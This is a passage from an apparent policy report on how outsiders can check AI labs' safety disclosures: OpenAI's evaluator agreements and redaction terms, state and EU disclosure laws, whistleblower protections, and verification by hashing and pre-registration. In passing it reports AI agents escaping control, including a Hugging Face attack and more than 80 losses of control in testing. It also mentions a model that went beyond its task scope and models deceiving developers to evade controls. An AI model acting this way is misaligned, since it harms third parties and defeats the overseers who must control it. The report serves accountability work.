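In the summer exercise, OpenAI had "sole discretion" over redactions, and the evaluators had no independent right to describe them. Apollo has better terms on both points. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words, as quoted by thezvi. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

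Suppose Apollo finds that one set of training tasks rewarded a model for concealing its mistakes, and OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the description of the tasks and how often this happened. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have removed the finding as well, and readers might not have known it existed. Under the November terms, Apollo should be able to write that training rewarded concealment in some tasks, that OpenAI removed the frequency, and that readers therefore can't tell whether the problem was common.

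The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is probably the less useful of these two protections. Almost any embarrassing finding from inside a lab will rest on confidential details, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason for a cut, often truthfully. The word "simply" also leaves room for mixed motives, so an assessor would need something like an incriminating email to show that embarrassment was the only motive. The right to explain the effect of a cut is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on anyone's motive.

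OpenAI may have another reason to be cautious about publication. California sued the company that same week, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, as ITPro reports. An assessor's evidence about similar incidents could end up in court, so OpenAI's lawyers might object to publishing it even if its safety staff wanted to.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a danger to its intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it could be unfavourable. Mother Jones lists the grounds for withholding but omits this limit, which makes the terms look worse than they are. But the limit is harder to enforce than the one on redactions, because Apollo knows what a redacted passage contained and may not know that a withheld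 dataset exists.

The attestation rule applies to anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a planned safety review because a deadline was near. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can look for independent proof, perhaps in the project's records, or ask OpenAI to attest that the review didn't take place. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

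This rule is reasonable because the engineer may be wrong or may know only half the story, and it gives the company a chance to correct her. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo can't prove it another way. A refusal would be informative if Apollo could say which fact was in question, as in "OpenAI declined to attest that it completed all planned reviews," but readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

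### Whether the other assessors have the same terms

Transluce's terms are like Apollo's in several respects. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, "other non-public information" is very broad, and Transluce's description doesn't include an equivalent of Apollo's rule about unfavourable findings.

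Transluce also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction could matter more than any redaction, since some models stay internal because the developer considers them unsafe to release. In September, OpenAI shelved its next Astra model, which did not stay within the scope of its tasks. If Transluce found a model like that to be deceptive, the public could read only about the better-behaved models that OpenAI had released.

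OpenAI had agreed to more than this in the spring, when METR drew on evaluations of internal models for its public *Frontier Risk Report*. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to be repeated periodically instead of waiting for a new model's release. This design better suits a risk that starts when staff begin using a model, which may be months before any customer does.

The complete findings, including those on internal-only models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare them with the published version and ask why anything is missing. In October, by contrast, even the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted report. Because the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, giving it the findings does more to check the company's managers than to inform outsiders.

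The same committee is the final level of appeal for disputes, and no outside arbitrator is involved. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve the problem, Transluce can also go to the committee directly. If the committee sided with OpenAI, Transluce could still tell readers that the restriction had affected its conclusions, and that possibility may make OpenAI more willing to compromise.

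OpenAI says the four assessors can publish once it has redacted confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. This general rule fits the October exercise about as well as it fits Apollo's agreement, because it doesn't specify who decides what is confidential or whether an assessor can describe the redactions. METR's terms therefore can't be inferred from Apollo's. METR and Redwood said in October that they expected greater transparency, but this expectation will be met only if METR has gained the right to describe redactions, which it lacked in the summer.

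OpenAI's protocols also include responsible disclosure periods, cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures. The disclosure periods will work like the deadlines for disclosing software flaws only if they end on a fixed date, whether or not the company has fixed the problem. A cooling-off period normally restricts job moves between two organisations for a set time. It could help here because an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to write a lenient report.

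### Objections to the access

Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is the clearest statement that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to understate them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made two more specific objections. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. An evaluator who can read staff messages might find a problem that nobody thought to mention and that the evaluator wouldn't have known to ask about in an interview.

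Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that her manager had ignored a warning would therefore have to let OpenAI know she was talking to Apollo. Some engineers would still come forward, but the risk is greatest for those with the most damaging information. The approved list could still work well for technical questions, where the engineers who built a system are the right people to ask.

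Mother Jones reports that Transluce is similarly restricted and can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce's own announcement doesn't mention a list of approved researchers, but it confirms that OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies with valuable secrets normally screen people this way, but the conflict-of-interest check could exclude a former OpenAI employee who knew exactly where to look. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI turns down, and it would help if it also reported which staff OpenAI turns down.

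Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's phrase "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such work ran in practice. He argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had real employee-level access and weren't hired to do a specific job. Korbak may have a grievance, but his point about specific jobs doesn't depend on his motives. Assessors given a defined question will mostly find problems related to it, and may miss problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

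thezvi takes a more mixed view, welcoming credible partners and valuable investigations that nobody had forced on OpenAI, but concluding that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention his September pledge. On that reading the company has replaced a demanding promise with an easier one and then kept the easier one. The pilots could also turn out to be a first step towards the original promise, which thezvi hopes they are.

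Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company have the final say on so much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) By that standard, none of the main engagements since 2023 would count as independent. The objection to different terms seems a bit too strong. Apollo and Goodfire do different work and need different access, but that is no reason for them to have different rights to describe redactions.

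OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, so that the industry can establish best practices. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

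The first reply is partly right, because nobody has run assessments like these for long enough to know whether they need six people or twenty, or how to let outsiders read internal messages without exposing employees' private lives. But evaluators had already written down a good deal. METR had published detailed proposals in October, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. There was also no standard when Altman made his pledge, so the lack of one can't explain why the terms are narrower than the pledge.

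The second reply is a new but vague promise. "Over time" sets no date, and access could increase slightly each year without ever resembling an employee's. Readers will be better able to check the promise after Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, when they can compare the two sets of terms.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic has moved further on access. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access. Anthropic also agreed that METR could publicly question redactions in that work. METR would be better placed than Anthropic to confirm whether this matches the access an employee has in practice, including the freedom to read internal messages and approach anyone.

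METR's November report on the speedup of Anthropic's research is already public, but it isn't a clean test of the pledge because METR began that work in August, a month before the pledge. The report's heavy redactions show that employee-level access might do little for readers by itself.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord, so each has at least a voluntary commitment to outside scrutiny. Periodic access, like that which Google and Meta gave METR for the spring report, can produce good public evidence without an evaluator permanently on site. But an evaluator who is present all year is more likely to notice when a company ignores a warning.

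### What can already be judged

The same five questions that apply to older promises of publication also work for these, with access added to what a lab might promise.

| Promise, and whom it binds | What it covers | Timing | Standard | Who could see a breach | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access (Anthropic) | Access for embedded evaluators | Granted to METR in October | What employees have | Evaluators and staff | Begun; depends on what METR can do in practice |
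| "Employee-like access" (OpenAI) | Access for embedded evaluators | First agreements in November | What employees have | Assessors and staff, and readers of the published terms | Not met in the first phase |
| White House Accord (six companies) | Independent assessments of safety controls | OpenAI's first agreements in November | Very easy to meet | Anyone, if a company arranged none | OpenAI has plausibly begun to keep it |
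| Apollo's agreement (OpenAI and Apollo) | Two reports, with the effect of redactions explained | Four months, with no announced start date | Methods, conclusions, limitations and unanswered questions | Anyone for a missing report; Apollo for an improper cut | Only the terms can be judged |
| Transluce's agreement (OpenAI and Transluce) | A report on released models, plus access requests | Six weeks from early December | AEF-1 for working conditions | Anyone for a missing report; Transluce and the board committee for an improper cut | Only the terms can be judged |

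OpenAI's pledge is the only one that outsiders can already say is unmet, because Transluce and Apollo were free to describe their terms. If OpenAI had kept the agreements secret, it could have announced "employee-like access" in November and few people could have contradicted it. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the terms to be published, since this made it look worse than secrecy would have.

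The new redaction terms will be hard to judge until an assessor finds something OpenAI doesn't want published. If the first reports contain only good news and no disputed cuts, readers won't know whether the terms worked or OpenAI never needed to use them. Transluce's visit should end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months would run until at least mid-March, even if they began on the day of the announcement.

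## Ways to check that a disclosure is complete and true

OpenAI's assessors will be able to compare what they see inside the company with what it lets them publish. Everyone else has to rely on other checks. Regulators and courts can demand documents, employees can report what they know, and independent testers can attack released models. Labs and evaluators can also keep records that would expose later changes.

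### Duties to publish and duties to tell a regulator

When a law makes a lab publish a result, anyone can compare it with other evidence. Disclosure only to a regulator may include details that no lab would publish, but the public then has to trust the regulator to read the material and act on it.

| Law | What the public gets | What the regulator gets | In force in December 2026? | Largest fine |
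|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Summaries of model reports, under the Code | Full model reports under the Code; other documents on request | Yes; powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical incidents | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
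| New York's RAISE Act | A transparency report with each new model | Reports of critical incidents | No; it begins on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the tests, but not to publish the results. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a full report on each new model. It publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI and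 Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The AI Office can compare a lab's full report with its public summary, which ordinary readers can't do. But the lab writes both documents, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a failed test that the lab left out of the full report.

California's law has applied since the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include this in its system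 card.

These duties cover less red-teaming than they seem to. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that helps a thief break into one company's computers probably falls outside this definition. Even for catastrophic risks, the law requires a summary without specifying that it include the number of testers, hours or attempts. A lab might be able to comply with a sentence like the invented one about a weakness "which we have since addressed".

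The rules on redactions are stricter. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

But a summary can omit a finding without redacting anything. If a developer never includes "9 times in 50" in its transparency report, it has no redaction to justify and, under this rule, no unredacted version to keep. The rule also covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't apply to the October post by METR and Redwood.

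SB 53 deals with truth more directly by forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The rule covers more than transparency reports, so a blog post could break it. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is small for a company like OpenAI, which reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. A bill analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

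The same amendments removed the public's right to risk assessments of models that developers use internally. Developers instead send summaries, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which are exempt from public records requests. California therefore relies entirely on its own officials to check what developers report about the systems that outsiders are least able to test.

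Those officials may not hear about every serious incident either. Most of SB 53's definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if it met that last definition.

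New York's Governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it requires transparency reports for new and substantially modified models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. The most useful difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can adopt rules to implement the law. It might be able to specify what an adequate summary contains, while SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to do so.

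None of the duties in force in the United States requires an independent person to check a lab's files. California's bill once included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to every internal report could count the exercises, compare them with the published ones and ask about the difference. But the audit would add little if the auditor saw only the documents the lab chose to supply.

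### What regulators and courts could bring out

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Punto Informatico later reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their agents.

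Such a request lets the AI Office check completeness, which readers of a system card can't do. It could ask a lab to list every outside evaluation in the past year and hand over the evaluators' reports. A lab that left one out would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for an incomplete answer. The Office still has to ask the right question, and the answers go to the Office rather than the public. Mondaq says only that authorities may publicise enforcement measures in some cases.

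The Office can also evaluate a model itself if a lab's answers are insufficient. This is a big change from May 2026, when European regulators depended on labs to volunteer access. OpenAI had by then offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos were moving more slowly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

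It isn't clear how far these powers reach inside a lab. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The AI Office might therefore obtain records of that attack more easily than the 61-page report on OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, so some information reaches regulators without a formal request.

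California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

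The first claim matters more for disclosure because it includes the allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. To prove this, the state will want to know what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made those statements. In pretrial discovery, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other, the state could ask for incident logs, internal emails, drafts of system cards, and the full and redacted versions of outside evaluators' reports. Correspondence about the October redactions would be especially informative because it could show whether OpenAI used its "sole discretion" to hide anything merely embarrassing.

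OpenAI could object that some of this is irrelevant or legally privileged. A judge could order the state to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement might end the case before much of the evidence came out in open court. So the state may learn a lot that the public never does. Bonta's office had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, the company told the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

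OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July. Bonta alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", yet he also cites OpenAI's publications about problems with monitoring its models. Other labs may conclude that publishing less is safer. This is one of the better arguments for making disclosure compulsory, because labs then couldn't reduce their legal risk by staying silent.

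### Employees and the three dismissed researchers

An employee can notice something that a regulator wouldn't know to request, such as a test that a manager cancelled or a paragraph that disappeared from a draft. SB 53 protects employees who report such things, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law's disclosure rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

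The law doesn't protect people who take the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator, and amendments removed contractors from its protections. Excluding contractors is a serious gap for red-teaming, because firms such as the four that attacked Astra probably include many of the people best able to recognise a misleading account of their work.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October. In it, OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter. The company also said it had not fired them for raising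 safety concerns.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the fullest account of the investigation, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with that researcher. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but here the setting may have deleted the best evidence for either side.

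Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email she wasn't supposed to access, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI risponde alle accuse dei tre dipendenti licenziati*.

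Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and its public statement doesn't name METR as the recipient. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had seen no more evidence than anyone else.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but doesn't know what they shared, can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep employment matters private, but it could tell staff in general terms which kinds of sharing weren't allowed. The three say they never received a written explanation themselves.

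SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who sends information to METR, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. It might protect an employee who warns OpenAI's own managers. If a covered employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. To meet that demanding standard, the company would have to present evidence it had kept private, at least to a court.

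A written rule about what staff may share would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal. Engineers can follow this rule without guessing, but it excludes one of the subjects that most worried OpenAI's researchers, who feared that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. METR might have to learn about such a problem at Anthropic some other way.

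The researchers also feared that OpenAI would cite the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. OpenAI did name METR as an assessor in November. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had urged Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing its full whistleblowing policy. But OpenAI's published policy evidently didn't settle what staff could say to an evaluator.

### Repeating the tests from outside

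Anyone with access to a released model can test it without the lab's permission. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which also tests models for OpenAI, launched a public collection of results covering 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons succeeds at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts on Astra were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

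A reader can compare figures like these with a lab's own. If a system card reported that testers had found no biological jailbreaks, a 2.9% success rate would be a good reason to ask how thoroughly they had searched. It wouldn't prove that the lab had lied, because the two tests might have used different definitions of success, or the lab might have changed its filters between them.

The tracker also publishes the numbers that were missing from OpenAI's account of the four firms. In a public contest in November, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, or 26%, broke any model. If a lab had picked four participants at random, there would have been about a 30% chance that none of them had broken anything. Professional firms are presumably much better than a random participant, but the contest shows why readers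 need to know who the testers were and how much testing they did.

These are a vendor's own figures. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, so outsiders can't repeat its tests exactly. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* also offers labs pre-release testing with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and the company might hesitate to publish a humiliating result about a customer. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It has shown at least one sign of independence by reporting that hidden instructions compromised one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the worst result in that test, even though it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

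Outsiders can't repeat a lab's tests of unreleased models or internal monitoring, because they have no access to either. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they too used publicly released ones. A lab could therefore describe its chatbot accurately, knowing that anyone can check, but describe its internal safeguards much less carefully.

Test results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the tested settings. A matching result from an independent tester suggests that the lab reported its test honestly, but both could have run a test that reveals little about real attackers.

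### Proving that nobody changed the report

A full report may stay secret for years. When the lab releases it, readers will have only the lab's word that this is the text the evaluators finished. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the report when it is finished would let readers check this.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single "9" to an "8" in the file produces a completely different one. Suppose METR and Redwood had run SHA-256 on their 61-page report the day they finished it and posted the resulting string publicly. If OpenAI released the report in 2028, anyone could run SHA-256 on the released file. If the two strings matched, the released file would be identical to the one METR and Redwood had finished.

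To cheat, someone would have to prepare a candid version and a flattering version with the same hash. With SHA-256, this would take about 2<sup>128</sup> (3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) attempts. A network of computers making 10<sup>21</sup> attempts per second would need roughly 11 billion years.

A plain hash can reveal withheld text if a reader already has most of the report. Suppose the lab releases everything except one number, in the sentence "the attack still worked __ times in 50". A reader can fill in each of the 51 possible numbers, calculate the hash each time and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeps the string secret until the full report comes out.

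Hashes can also verify a redacted report. The evaluator divides the report into passages *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, adds a different random string *r*<sub>i</sub> to each, and calculates

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *H* is the hash function. The evaluator then hashes all the results together and publishes only

*R* = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, …, *h*<sub>n</sub>)

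Later, the lab releases the text and random string for each passage it discloses, and only *h*<sub>i</sub> for the others. Readers calculate the hashes of the disclosed passages, combine them with the hashes the lab supplied, and compare the result with *R*. If it matches, they know that nobody has rewritten the disclosed text and exactly how many passages are missing.

Hashing doesn't prove that a report is true, because a false report can be hashed too. It also doesn't prove that the report is complete, because the evaluator may have softened the text before hashing it, or the lab may have excluded an entire system from the test. A lab could also hash both a candid report and a flattering one, then reveal only the flattering one. The evaluator should therefore be the one to publish the hashes, with one for each exercise, and state which exercise each hash belongs to. If the lab never releases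 the report, readers learn only that some file existed.

Security researchers use hashes this way, posting the hash of an unpublished finding to prove later that they had it. SB 53 makes developers keep the originals of redacted documents, but doesn't require a hash. The Attorney General would have to trust the developer's copy unless someone else had kept one. If a hash were on record, the Attorney General could check in a few seconds whether the copy had been altered.

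### Registering tests in advance

A hash at the end of an exercise can't show which other exercises a lab abandoned or hid. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem by asking researchers to register clinical trials before they enrol the first patient. Many leading journals refuse to publish a trial that was registered late or not at all. Some researchers still don't publish their results, but outsiders can use the registry to list those trials and ask why.

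A register for red-teaming could record the target, the testers, the planned hours or attempts, the definition of success and the date by which results are due. If a lab registered 20 sets of attacks and published one, readers would know about the other 19. They would also see if the lab had promised to count any harmful answer as a success but later counted only severe ones. Registration would also remove most of the doubt about whether a result exists, and in Dye's model that doubt allows a developer to stay silent.

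Human red-teamers can't register their attacks in advance, since they choose each one in response to the last, but they can register who will do the work, for how long and what they will test. An unreleased model is harder to register because its name or existence may be secret. The lab could publish a hash of the entry combined with a random string, then reveal both when the model comes out. The register should still show a date by which the lab must reveal the entry, or the lab could keep an embarrassing one sealed forever.

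A lab could get around the register by running a private trial first, then registering only the exercises it expected to go well. An outside evaluator would have trouble hiding a whole engagement from its own staff, but a developer's internal team could easily hide one. The AI Office, and perhaps an auditor, could compare a lab's register with its internal files, but readers could not. Registration would therefore work best for outside evaluations, where at least two organisations know about the test.

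### Confirming that a fix works

A lab's response to a finding needs to be checked separately. Neither METR nor Redwood has checked the patches OpenAI made after the summer exercise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* accepts that third parties can help confirm claims about safeguards, so asking them to confirm fixes shouldn't be controversial in principle.

The simplest method is for someone outside the lab to repeat the original attack on the repaired system. A few attempts may be enough for an ordinary software bug, such as a wrong permission setting, but a jailbreak that works only some of the time may need hundreds, as the rule of three implies.

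Whoever confirms the fix should also try variations that the developer hasn't seen, in case it blocks only the original phrasing. The original testers already understand the weakness, but a different evaluator is less likely to repeat their assumptions. Either would need renewed access, and METR's planned second assessment at OpenAI would be a good opportunity for this check.

A published confirmation that a repair worked needs little detail. It could give the general type of weakness, the number of attempts and successes before and after the repair, who repeated the attack, and the version and date tested. None of these would help an attacker much once the repair worked. The version and date are necessary because a later update can undo the repair, and the lab would then need to have it confirmed again.
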